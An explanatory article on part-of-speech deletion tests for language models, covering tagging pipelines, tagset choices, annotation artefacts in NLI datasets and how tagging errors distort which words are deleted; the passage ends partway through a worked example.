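# Deleting Words by Part of Speech to Test What Language Models Rely On: Syntax, Meaning or Particular Words

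## What is a part-of-speech deletion test, and what is it meant to separate?

In a part-of-speech deletion test, a researcher labels each word of a text as a noun, a verb, a preposition and so on, deletes every word with a chosen label, and measures how much worse a language model does on what remains. For example, deleting the prepositions from "The dog ran from the child" leaves "The dog ran the child."

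| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Intact | The dog ran from the child |
| Nouns deleted | The ran from the |
| Function words deleted | dog ran child |
| Only nouns kept | dog child |

Without the nouns, a reader still knows that someone or something ran away from someone or something else. "Dog ran child" identifies the participants and the action, and English word order suggests that the dog did the running, but the reader can't tell whether it ran to, from, past or with the child. "Dog child" conveys little more than a topic. None of these deletions removes only grammar or only meaning, which causes much of the difficulty with the method.

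### Word classes

A part of speech, or word class, is a grammatical category such as noun, verb, determiner or preposition. Experiments like this involve millions of words, too many to label by hand, so researchers use a tagger, a program that gives each word one label from a fixed list called a tagset. Tagsets vary between taggers.

Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are content words. They name things, actions and qualities, and new ones keep entering the language. Function words serve a mainly grammatical purpose. They include determiners (*the*, *a*), prepositions (*from*, *of*), conjunctions (*and*, *because*) and auxiliary verbs (*is*, *will*). In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) compared the two groups in 186 languages and found that in every one, a small set of function words makes up a disproportionately large share of the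 text.

The line between content words and function words is not clear-cut, and pronouns are often hard to place. Yang and colleagues don't count them as function words because a pronoun often serves as a subject or object, so deleting "she" removes a participant in the event as well as a grammatical cue. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, instead count everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as function words, including pronouns, numbers and punctuation. In their worked example, they group the auxiliary *will* with the verbs but *is* with the function words.

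### Syntax, word meaning and word identity

Researchers hope to tell apart three things that a model might draw on.

Syntax is the way words combine into a sentence. English expresses it through word order, function words and inflection, which is a change in a word's form to mark features such as number or tense. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ only in word order. O'Connor and Andreas use nearly the same pair, and point out that newspaper articles opening with the two sentences would probably end very differently. Inflection can also change who does what to whom. In "the dog was biting" the dog is the attacker, and in "the dog was bitten" it is the victim, though only the form of one verb has changed.

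Lexical semantics is the meaning of individual words, apart from how a sentence combines them. "Dog bites man" and "dog licks man" have the same word order, word classes and inflection, and differ only in the meaning of the verb.

Word identity is the question of which particular word form is present. "The cat is on the couch" and "the cat is on the sofa" describe one scene with one grammar, but for a program that counts words they are different sentences. A model can learn that the string "couch" tends to go with a certain answer, for reasons that have nothing to do with furniture. (This is a real case, described below.)

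Synonym swaps that preserve a sentence's meaning are hard to find. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a dataset that contains the sentence "That is the way the system works". Replacing "system" with "framework" roughly preserves the sense. Replacing "way" with "road", a synonym in some contexts, makes the sentence nonsense, although every word still has the same part of speech.

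Invented words are another way to separate the three. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for a 20-sentence story in a language identical to English, except that made-up words replace the content words. This keeps English word order, function words and endings but leaves no familiar content words to recognise. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and replaces every word with its part-of-speech tag, leaving only a grammatical outline. Models trained on these outlines reliably learned an author's patterns for only 3 of 8 authors, which suggests that grammar at that level of detail does not vary much between writers.

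### Language models and the inference task

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It treats the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The product is the probability of the whole sequence:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Some models, including BERT, which appears in many deletion experiments, learn instead to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Either way, the developer first trains the model on a large body of ordinary text. A researcher can then fine-tune it for a particular task by continuing the training on labelled examples, which changes the model's internal weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher writes an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, and takes the model's continuation as the answer. The difference matters here because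 fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples gives a model many chances to learn the quirks of one dataset, whereas a prompt contains a handful of examples at most.

Much of this literature uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the premise "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" and the hypothesis "Dan bought a bedding item". The label is contradiction, because a Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. Deleting the nouns, including names, leaves "bought a from a Thai" and "bought a". No one could label that pair confidently, so if a model often labels such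 pairs correctly, something other than the intended reasoning must be helping it.

### Where the test came from

Researchers were removing parts of an input to see what matters before they applied the method to word classes. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) took trained networks, erased a single dimension of a word's vector, a single unit inside the network or a whole word, and measured how much the log-likelihood of the correct label changed. On sentences from film reviews, erasing "masterpiece" or "sweetest" hurt their best model most. Some words had negative importance, meaning the model did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film flat but praised a performance.

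Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the word-level version as a subtraction:

importance of word *i* = p(predicted label | full sentence) − p(predicted label | sentence without word *i*)

A part-of-speech deletion test deletes all the words of one type, such as nouns or prepositions, at once. It usually measures accuracy over a whole dataset rather than confidence on one sentence.

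The method also grew out of the discovery that a model can predict many of the labels in NLI datasets without seeing the premise. To build SNLI, one of the largest of these datasets, researchers showed crowd workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which in principle don't contain enough information to do the task. The classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it scored 52–54%, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues ran the same check, called the hypothesis-only baseline, with a neural network on ten datasets. Their model scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat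 the most-common-label guess on six of the ten.

The classifiers relied on annotation artefacts, accidental patterns that let a model guess labels without doing the intended task. Crowd workers could quickly contradict a caption about some activity by writing that nobody was there or that everyone was asleep. In the SNLI sample that Poliak and colleagues examined, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". The workers' instructions may have added to the problem. They included a sample contradiction that put some pets on a couch, and Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, later found that 81% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "couch" were contradictions.

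Replacing the crowd workers with language models did not help. When Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the same instructions, hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the output, compared with 72% on the human-written sentences. GPT-4 alone used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Some dataset builders now screen for such cues, including Chomphooyod and colleagues, who filtered out pairs that a simple word-counting classifier could label correctly.

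A high hypothesis-only score does not show which kind of cue the model used. When Poliak and colleagues examined their datasets more closely, they found all three kinds. In SNLI, particular words indicated the label. In a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, the hypothesis-only model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which requires some grasp of what the nouns mean. A third dataset contained automatic paraphrases, and the bad ones were often ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

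Deleting words by part of speech is a finer-grained test than deleting a whole sentence. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) tagged the words in MultiNLI by part of speech, deleted one class at a time or kept only a few classes, and measured how well BERT could still label the sentence pairs.

### The inference and its two weak steps

The reasoning behind the test is that if a model still performs well after a word class is deleted, it did not need that class. Talman and colleagues apply this reasoning to the dataset. Sentence pairs without nouns make little sense, so they argue that if BERT labels many of them correctly, the dataset must contain cues that give the answer away.

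A model may use information it doesn't need. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for the hypothesis-only case. They picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model trained on full pairs gave the new label in 76–90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. The model therefore mostly used the premise, even where the original label could have been predicted without it.

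Gururangan and colleagues had been more pessimistic. They found that three strong NLI models scored about 14 to 15 points lower on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, and concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But those examples may simply be harder. Rewriting the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed tests more directly whether a model uses the premise.

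The basic inference has two weak steps, even when a researcher claims only "need". It treats a word class as a kind of information, and it treats cut text as normal text with something missing.

Nouns carry syntax as well as meaning and word identity, since they have plural endings and serve as subjects and objects. Deleting function words removes meaning along with grammar, as the loss of "from" did in the running-dog example, but leaves word order and most inflection intact. In the MultiNLI experiment, one noun-less pair that BERT correctly labelled a contradiction had the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". The contrast between "not all" and "every single" is a decent reason for that label, and a person might well choose it too, so BERT need not have relied on any artefact to get the pair right.

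Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. SNLI hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words. In a reading test, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the originals. An unchanged answer to an odd input is therefore poor evidence that the remaining words contain the answer. A lower score is also ambiguous, because it may result from lost information or just from unfamiliar input.

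Stronger models can sometimes work out what is missing, which complicates the test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 large language models multiple-choice items with the question removed. GPT-5 still got 55.7% right on grade-school science, well above chance. In some of the written reasoning they analysed, the model had tried to guess the question. The guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model's final answer was correct, and 9% of the time when it was wrong. A model that can restore a missing question can presumably restore some missing nouns, and its score would then stay high even though it depended on the information in those nouns.

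## How is a text tagged and cut, step by step?

Deleting a word class takes only a few lines of code. This version removes the nouns:

```
words   = split(text)
tags    = tagger(words)
classes = [coarse_class(t) for t in tags]
kept    = [w for w, c in zip(words, classes) if c != "noun"]
cut     = join(kept, " ")
input   = subword_tokenizer(cut)
```

For "The dog ran from the child", the first two lines split the sentence into six words and label them determiner, noun, verb, preposition, determiner and noun. The fourth line drops "dog" and "child", and the fifth joins the remaining words into "The ran from the". The last line divides this text into tokens using the language model's own method.

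A keep-only condition uses the same code with the test reversed. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, a study of shortened prompts and answers, write both operations as one kind of filter. A text is a sequence of words x = (w₁, …, wₙ), g(w) is the tag of word w, and S is the set of tags to keep:

filter(x, S) = the words wᵢ for which g(wᵢ) is in S, in their original order

If S contains only the noun tags, the filter keeps the nouns. If S contains every tag except those, it deletes them.

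### Splitting and tagging

Cutting a text at the spaces isn't enough to split it into words, because commas and full stops are attached to words and some words have separable parts. The usual convention splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", so deleting auxiliary verbs can leave "n't" behind. It also splits "beekeeper's" into "beekeeper" and "'s", each with its own tag. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, compared a language model's internal activity with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Their printed noun-only example leaves "beekeeper's" whole, so it keeps the possessive ending, a piece of grammar, in a condition that should contain only nouns.

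A tagger then labels each word with its part of speech. Most of these studies use a tagger from one of three free software libraries: NLTK, spaCy or Stanza. NLTK's standard English tagger is an averaged perceptron. It scores each possible tag for a word by adding up learned weights for clues such as the word's ending, its neighbours and the tags of the two words before it, then picks the tag with the highest total. Talman and colleagues use this tagger, and Kauf and colleagues also tag with NLTK. SpaCy and Stanza use neural networks. O'Connor and Andreas use spaCy, as do Adeyemi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues use Stanza, which also works out which word depends on which. They need this information because they move function words in one condition instead of deleting them.

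*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports 97% accuracy for spaCy's small English model, the one Adeyemi and colleagues used, and 99% for a Russian one. Hebrew tagging was too inaccurate, so the study left Hebrew out of the experiments that needed tagging.

A researcher has to tag the text before cutting it, because the tagger relies on words that the cut will remove. In "The play ended", the determiner shows that "play" is a noun. If the researcher deletes determiners first, the tagger gets only "play ended", where "play" could be mistaken for a verb. A researcher who wants several cut versions of a text therefore tags it once and makes every cut from the same tags.

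This is easy to get wrong in a pipeline with many stages. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Chokshi, 2026) describes a prompt shortener built from eleven techniques, each of which takes in text and returns text. One uses NLTK's tagger and keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives, numerals, question words and negations. The strongest setting uses all eleven, and two that remove function words appear ahead of the tag-based one in Chokshi's list. If the program runs them in that order, the tagger labels prompts that have already lost their articles and auxiliaries.

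Some deletions need no tagger. Chokshi's function-word technique deletes the words on a fixed list of articles and auxiliaries, including "have" and "do". The list is predictable, but it doesn't distinguish the auxiliary in "I have eaten" from the main verb in "I have a dog", so the technique would reduce the second sentence to "I dog".

### From fine tags to coarse classes

School grammars usually count about eight parts of speech, but taggers distinguish many more. The most common tagset for English comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-corrected text from the early 1990s. It has 36 word tags, listed in the textbook chapter *Overview of English Syntax* (UWM Pressbooks). Nouns have four tags (singular or plural, common or proper) and verbs have six, not counting modals such as "may" and "should".

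A researcher who wants to delete "the verbs" therefore has to say which tags count as verbs, and can easily leave one out. Adeyemi and colleagues' formula keeps the whole family of verb tags at one level of reduction, but the list in their appendix omits VBP, the tag for present-tense verbs with subjects like "I" or "they". If their code follows the list, it keeps the verb in "the dog barks" but deletes the one in "the dogs bark".

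Many studies instead use a ready-made set of coarse classes, and two of these sets have "universal" in their names. The older one, which comes with NLTK, has 12 classes and counts auxiliaries as verbs. The other comes from Universal Dependencies, a project that labels text in many languages by one scheme, and has 17 classes, including a separate one for auxiliaries. The "is" in "She is tall" is a verb in the first set and an auxiliary in the second, so deleting verbs removes it under the first set but not the second, even if the tagging is perfect in both cases.

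Some Penn tags also combine words that a researcher might want to separate. The tag IN covers both prepositions such as "of" and subordinating conjunctions such as "unless". In example sentences from UWM Pressbooks, CoreNLP, another tagging program, labelled "if" as a preposition and "when" as an adverb. Deleting only the words tagged as coordinating conjunctions removes "and" and "but" and leaves "if", "when" and "because".

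Negation words also fall into different classes. In the Penn scheme, "not" is an adverb and "no" before a noun is a determiner. Yang and colleagues also list "no" as a determiner. Deleting the determiners from "There are no eggs" leaves "There are eggs", which reverses the meaning. Chokshi protects negations from deletion for this reason, but most of the other studies treat them like any other member of their class.

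### Choosing how much to cut

Word classes differ greatly in size. Talman and colleagues deleted eight classes, one at a time, from the sentence pairs of the MultiNLI inference dataset. In the test data, they deleted 81,882 nouns, 57,914 verbs, 32,921 determiners and only 4,233 numerals. Based on their counts, the whole test set contains about 323,000 words and punctuation marks, so deleting the nouns removes about a quarter of it, while deleting the numerals removes just over 1%.

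The eight classes together cover about 77% of the test set. The rest includes prepositions, which Talman and colleagues deleted only together with determiners, conjunctions and other classes, in the keep-only conditions.

Adeyemi and colleagues instead remove more and more in nested steps. One of their test items is a school maths problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. With correct tags, their rules change its last sentence like this:

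| Level | What remains | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market? |
| 1 | Everything except determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modals | How much dollars does she make day farmers ' market ? |
| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | dollars does make day farmers market |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | dollars day farmers market |

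A fourth level keeps only the first 15 words of level 3. Since each level only removes words from the previous one, Adeyemi and colleagues attribute any change in accuracy between neighbouring levels to the words removed at that step. But the step from level 1 to level 2 removes adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, question words and punctuation together. The text in this example also stops being recognisable as a question, which may matter more than the loss of any one class. Chokshi's program keeps question words and restores a final question mark, so the text still reads as a question.

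Some texts don't contain every word class. The example sentence in Kauf and colleagues has no adverbs, so their "nouns, verbs and adjectives" version is identical to their "all content words" version. If a text contains nothing that the filter keeps, Adeyemi and colleagues send the model the original text. For example, "Who is she?" has no noun or number, so the model would receive it whole at level 3. This should be rare in benchmark questions, but in a dataset of very short sentences it would put intact text into one of the harshest conditions.

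Deleting words can also make a test item unusable. Yang and colleagues evaluated their models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. Some pairs differ only in a determiner, such as "this dog" and "these dog", and become identical when it is deleted. Yang and colleagues removed the BLiMP categories that depended on a function word, along with any pairs that had become identical. They dropped a pair from every condition if they had to drop it from one, so that all the models were tested on the same pairs.

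### Punctuation, rejoining and padding

Studies handle punctuation in several ways. Kauf and colleagues put all words in lower case and removed punctuation within sentences, except hyphens and apostrophes. They kept the final full stop in every version because they used the model's internal state there to represent the whole sentence. They cleaned the uncut sentences in the same way, so the cut and uncut versions differ only in their words.

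Talman and colleagues kept the punctuation when they deleted a single word class. One of their premises without nouns is "The, or Where the?" and another has an opening bracket but no closing one. The remaining commas and brackets show roughly where phrases began and ended.

Adeyemi and colleagues rejoin the words with single spaces, which leaves a space before each remaining comma or full stop. Their intact prompts don't have these extra spaces, so level 1 differs from level 0 in formatting as well as in words. This probably has little effect on a large model, but it's easy to avoid by splitting and rejoining the intact text too. Chokshi cleans up the spacing and repeated punctuation at the end.

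Cut texts are also shorter, and programs that process many texts together usually need them to be the same length. Researchers make up the difference with padding, meaningless filler tokens that they normally block the model from using. O'Connor and Andreas shortened the text before a passage and measured how well a model predicted the passage. They put the padding at the start, so the surviving words stayed next to the passage. If a researcher filled the space with earlier text instead, the model would lose some words and gain others, and its score would reflect both changes.

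The model's own tokenizer runs last. It may split a rare word into several pieces, and a piece like "exec" from "nonexecutive" has no part of speech, so the researcher has to delete words before they are split. Deletion can change how the tokenizer divides or represents the remaining words. GPT-2, for example, treats "dog" at the very start of a text as a different token from "dog" after a space, so deleting "The" from "The dog ran" changes the token for "dog". Yang and colleagues trained their models from scratch and could build a new tokenizer for each altered version of the text, but researchers who test an existing model have to use the tokenizer it came with.

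### Masking, tags and substitutes

Deletion removes a word's meaning, its identity, its part of speech and its place in the sentence all at once. Other operations remove fewer of these. This table applies five of them to the nouns in one sentence:

| Operation | Result | What the model still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the nouns | The ran from the | The other words, in order |
| Keep only the nouns | dog child | The nouns, in order |
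| Mask the nouns | The ___ ran from the ___ | The other words, and where something is missing |
| Replace nouns with their tag | The NOUN ran from the NOUN | The other words, and the class of each missing word |
| Substitute other nouns | The spoon ran from the week | The full sequence of word classes, with the wrong nouns |

A researcher can mask words in two ways. BERT has a special symbol for a hidden word, which can replace each noun. Yang and colleagues instead left the function words in the text and blocked the model's attention to and from them. Attention is how these models pass information between words. Blocking it leaves an empty placeholder at each position, and in their tests this harmed the models less than deletion did.

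Replacing words with their tags removes their identity and most of their meaning but preserves the grammatical outline. One of Yang and colleagues' conditions does something similar to function words, replacing all the words in each of five classes with a single word. Every determiner becomes "the", for example, and every auxiliary becomes "will". "A dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" becomes "the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden". A reader can still see that a determiner comes before each "dog" but can no longer tell that there are two dogs.

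Replacing a word with another of the same class leaves the sequence of tags unchanged, but finer tags preserve more of the grammar. If all nouns shared one tag, "spoon" could replace "dogs", turning "the dogs run" into the ungrammatical "the spoon run". Penn tags distinguish singular from plural nouns, so only another plural could replace "dogs".

Deleting words shortens a sentence, which might by itself harm the comparison with the brain scans. To check for this, Kauf and colleagues made lists as long as their noun-only sentences, using random nouns from the whole dataset. In a separate control, they replaced every word in a sentence with a random word of any class. Yang and colleagues' shuffled condition is also looser than same-class substitution. It kept the function words' positions fixed but let any function word appear in any of them, as in "by dog in happily chasing at dog by will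 garden".

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* doesn't use a tagger. Besides the invented content words described earlier, it also prompts the model to invent only the nouns, only the main verbs or only the function words, and to keep the rest of English unchanged. In the main-verb version, endings such as the past tense *-ed* stay English. The model sorts the words itself, so the researcher doesn't control exactly which ones change.

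### The same word in different classes

Two studies that say they deleted function words may have deleted different words. Kauf and colleagues' example sentence is "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". The version that keeps only function words is "in every to that", because they count "it" as a noun and "is" as a verb. O'Connor and Andreas count "is" as a function word.

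| Study | "is" | Pronouns | Numerals | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kauf and colleagues | Verb | Nouns | Not content words | Mostly stripped beforehand |
| O'Connor and Andreas | Function word | Function words, by their definition | Function words | Function words |
| Talman and colleagues | Verb | Separate class | Separate class | Left in when one class is deleted |
| Yang and colleagues | Function word | Not function words | Not function words | Left in |
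| Adeyemi and colleagues | Verb | Deleted from level 2 | Always kept | Deleted from level 2 |

Pronouns are the most confusing case. O'Connor and Andreas define them as function words, as does *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. But Kauf and colleagues, who include Andreas, say they followed O'Connor and Andreas in counting pronouns as nouns. O'Connor and Andreas's code may have differed from their written definition.

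Yang and colleagues explain their choices in more detail than the others. They exclude pronouns, whose deletion can remove a participant, and also numerals and words of degree, because in many languages these behave more like adjectives than determiners. To build their list, they collected words with the chosen tags from two hand-labelled collections of English, then dropped obvious labelling errors and words that occurred fewer than ten times. This left 116 words, which they print in full.

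These choices can matter a great deal in a short sentence. Here is what five of the published rules do to "She is the owner of three dogs.", assuming the tagger makes no mistakes:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Kauf and colleagues: keep content words | she is owner dogs. |
| O'Connor and Andreas: keep content words | owner dogs |
| Talman and colleagues: keep nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | is owner dogs |
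| Yang and colleagues: delete function words | she owner three dogs . |
| Adeyemi and colleagues: level 1 | She is owner three dogs . |

A person could easily reconstruct the original from the last two versions. "Owner dogs" leaves out who the owner is and how many dogs there are, and could just as well come from a sentence about dogs that had lost their owner. If a model did badly on that version and well on Yang and colleagues', the cause could be the missing "she" and "three" rather than grammar.

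## How do tagging errors change what is deleted?

Those comparisons assumed perfect tags, but real taggers make mistakes. When nouns are deleted, a noun tagged as something else stays in the text, and a word wrongly tagged as a noun is deleted too.

One tagging error can spoil two deletion conditions. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova) gives the sentence "The glue sets in five minutes", in which "sets" was tagged as a noun. With that error, deleting the verbs removes nothing, while deleting the nouns also removes the verb "sets" and leaves "The in five".

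### Accuracy per word and per sentence

Most words are easy to tag. A program that ignores context and gives every word its most common tag is right about 85–90% of the time on ordinary text, so a tagger that scores 90% does little or no better than this simple method.

Wahde and colleagues tested NLTK's standard tagger, which several deletion studies use, on random samples from two hand-labelled collections. It tagged 97.4% of words correctly in the Penn Treebank but only 91.7% in the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts from the 1960s. The first figure probably overstates the tagger's accuracy, because it was trained on the Penn Treebank. The second may be slightly too low, because the two collections follow different labelling rules and some of the "errors" may come from converting both to one set of coarse classes. A neural tagger from 2018 did better than NLTK's on the Brown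 corpus, at 94.9%, and about the same on the Penn Treebank.

Informal text isn't always harder to tag, provided the tagger has trained on similar text. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) fine-tuned six language models to tag a hand-labelled collection of English web text. The models scored between 98.3% and 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for UDPipe 2, a conventional neural tagger. Matsuda and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the tags during earlier training, so their advantage over UDPipe 2 may be smaller on new text.

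Language models tag words less accurately when a researcher only prompts them. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of about 74,000 words of Arabic, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 tagged 91.5% and 92.6% of the words correctly from instructions alone. Adding ten similar, labelled sentences to the prompt raised the scores to 94.2% and 94.8%.

Prompting may still be the better choice for unusual English. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on English letters from 1690 to 1784, with spellings such as "grat" for "great" and "destress" for "distress". The models had to choose from well over a hundred fine-grained labels. They scored about 97%, compared with 94.3% for CLAWS, a conventional tagger. But their macro F1, an average that counts every label equally,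 was only about 87%, so the mistakes were concentrated in the rarer labels. Some of these mistakes would not affect a deletion test, since a researcher who deletes all nouns will still delete a noun that was labelled as the wrong kind of noun.

Some recent studies use much less accurate taggers. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) trained its own taggers from scratch, and the English one tagged about 82% of words correctly, which is lower than the context-free method usually scores.

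Accuracy per word also sounds better than accuracy per sentence. In 2011, good taggers labelled about 97.3% of words correctly but got every word right in only 56% of sentences. The last column of this table shows how quickly errors add up over a 20-word sentence if each word has the same independent chance of a mistake:

| Tagger and text | Words right | Sentences entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned language model, English web text | 98.6% | 75% |
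| NLTK, Penn Treebank | 97.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 with ten examples, Arabic | 94.8% | 34% |
| NLTK, Brown corpus | 91.7% | 18% |
| Tagger trained from scratch, English | 82% | 2% |

Real mistakes aren't independent, so these are rough figures.

The human labels are also imperfect. Wahde and colleagues put the share of wrong or ambiguous labels at around 3% of words, and mention that Christopher Manning, who analysed the Stanford tagger's errors in 2011, thought even this figure might be too low. Some of the errors Manning studied involved a familiar word in an unfamiliar class, or a word whose class depended on distant context. In others, the right tag was unclear. For example, in "She was surprised when she came home", "surprised" is a verb if something surprised her as she came in, and an adjective if it describes the state she was already in.

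Better machine learning can't do much about labels that people apply inconsistently, or about words that don't clearly fit any category. A tagger can learn the habits of one group of annotators, which may be how the fine-tuned models scored above 97%.

In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 91.1% on 202 words when it only had to tag them, and many of its "errors" were defensible. The paper concludes that well-instructed language models are effectively flawless at tagging, but 202 words are too few to support that. A defensible tag can also cause trouble in a deletion test if the tagger doesn't apply it consistently. For example, "hot" in "hot dog" could reasonably be an adjective or part of a compound noun. If the tagger switches between the two, deleting nouns removes "hot" from some sentences but not others.

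### Where taggers go wrong

To find difficult cases, Wahde and colleagues collected example sentences from Wiktionary, each with one word of known class, and kept those on which at least one of four taggers failed. They removed ambiguous cases by hand, which left 2,227 sentences. They did not use the neural tagger to select the sentences, yet it got only 86.8% of the chosen words right.

Many of the mistakes involved endings that more than one part of speech can have. Words in *-s* such as "faces" and "bears" can be plural nouns or present-tense verbs, and the taggers wrongly tagged verbs as nouns more often than the reverse, so deleting nouns would tend to remove some verbs too. Words in *-ing* can be nouns, verbs or adjectives ("shipping", "googling", "annoying"), and words in *-ed* can be verbs or adjectives ("requested", "cursed").

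Neighbouring words don't always show a word's part of speech. "To" comes before a noun in "I go to church every day" and before a verb in "It is time to board the aircraft", and the four older taggers often confused the two. One mistake can also lead to another. In "I like my whisky neat", NLTK's tagger labelled "whisky" an adjective and then "neat" a noun. Deleting the words it tagged as nouns would leave "I like my whisky", removing the adjective and keeping the only noun.

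Some kinds of text make these confusions more likely:

- **Questions** change the usual word order. NLTK's tagger took "bear" for a noun in "How does this bear on the question?"
- **Commands** often begin with a word that could be a noun, as in "Water the plants" or "Book a table". The taggers also had trouble with newer verbs, such as "text" in "please text me".
- **Headlines** leave out the articles and auxiliaries that would help a tagger. In "Council plans cuts", both "plans" and "cuts" could be either a noun or a verb.
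- **Lower-cased text** hides names. In "i met will and rose", a tagger might label the two people as an auxiliary and a verb, and they would then survive the deletion of nouns.

A researcher can avoid the last problem by tagging the text before converting it to lower case, but some datasets come without capitals, including the film-review snippets that Tichý and colleagues used in another test.

Conversation is also hard to tag and parse accurately. Yang and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia instead of speech addressed to children because they had no accurate parser for such speech (a parser is a program that works out which word depends on which). *CAIT* (2026) describes a toolkit built for conversations between children and adults. The paper compares a specialised parser with the standard version of Stanza, the library that Yang and colleagues use, and traces many of standard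 Stanza's systematic errors to its training on written text. The toolkit includes a Stanza tagger retrained on hand-labelled conversation.

Error rates also differ between classes. In medieval Romance texts, *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs* (2026) found adjectives and adverbs harder to tag than prepositions and conjunctions. For modern English, UCREL, a research centre at Lancaster University, published an error rate for each of the 57 tags in the British National Corpus. The tag for the base form of an ordinary verb, as in "they walk", has the highest rate and is wrong 15% of the times it appears, while the tag for "did" is almost never wrong. Some of the words wrongly tagged as base forms may be verbs in another form, which a researcher deleting all verbs would remove anyway.

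Some function words are still prone to tagging errors, however. The Wiktionary test included 16 conjunctions, and none of the taggers labelled any of them correctly. These were presumably unusual uses, since the selection favoured hard cases, but a study that deletes conjunctions would leave them in the text.

### "Brooding" and "wondering"

In published deletion studies, some words remain that seemingly should have been deleted. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) again used NLTK's tagger and extended their earlier experiment to more tasks, including classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One reviewer wrote that a film "proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study". With the adjectives deleted, the sentence still contains "brooding": "it proves quite as an, brooding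 character study".

The deletion removed "compelling" and "intense" but left "brooding". The tagger probably took it for a verb because of its *-ing* ending. Many opinion words have the same ending, including "annoying", "boring" and "touching". If the tagger often misses them, a model could keep relying on adjectives in a test meant to remove them all. A program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms still rated the cut sentence as positive, although "brooding" wasn't necessarily the reason. We can't tell from one printed example how common the problem was.

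Chokshi reports what looks like the same problem in the prompt shortener's tag-based step, which occasionally keeps wrongly tagged gerunds, such as "wondering", that a person would remove. But "wondering" is a verb in "I was wondering if you could", the polite opening that Chokshi wants to delete, so a tagger that labels it as a verb is right and a rule that keeps verbs should keep it.

The word is kept because it belongs to a content class, even though it adds nothing to the request, so more accurate tagging would not remove it. Another of Chokshi's techniques handles this problem by deleting whole phrases that appear on a hand-written list.

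### How a few errors spread

Two measures describe how well a tagger handles one class:

recall = nouns labelled as nouns ÷ all nouns

precision = nouns labelled as nouns ÷ all words labelled as nouns

Low recall leaves nouns in the text, and low precision removes other words.

Suppose a text has 1,000 words in 50 sentences, with 20 words and 5 nouns in each. That makes 250 nouns. If the tagger's recall and precision for nouns are both 96%:

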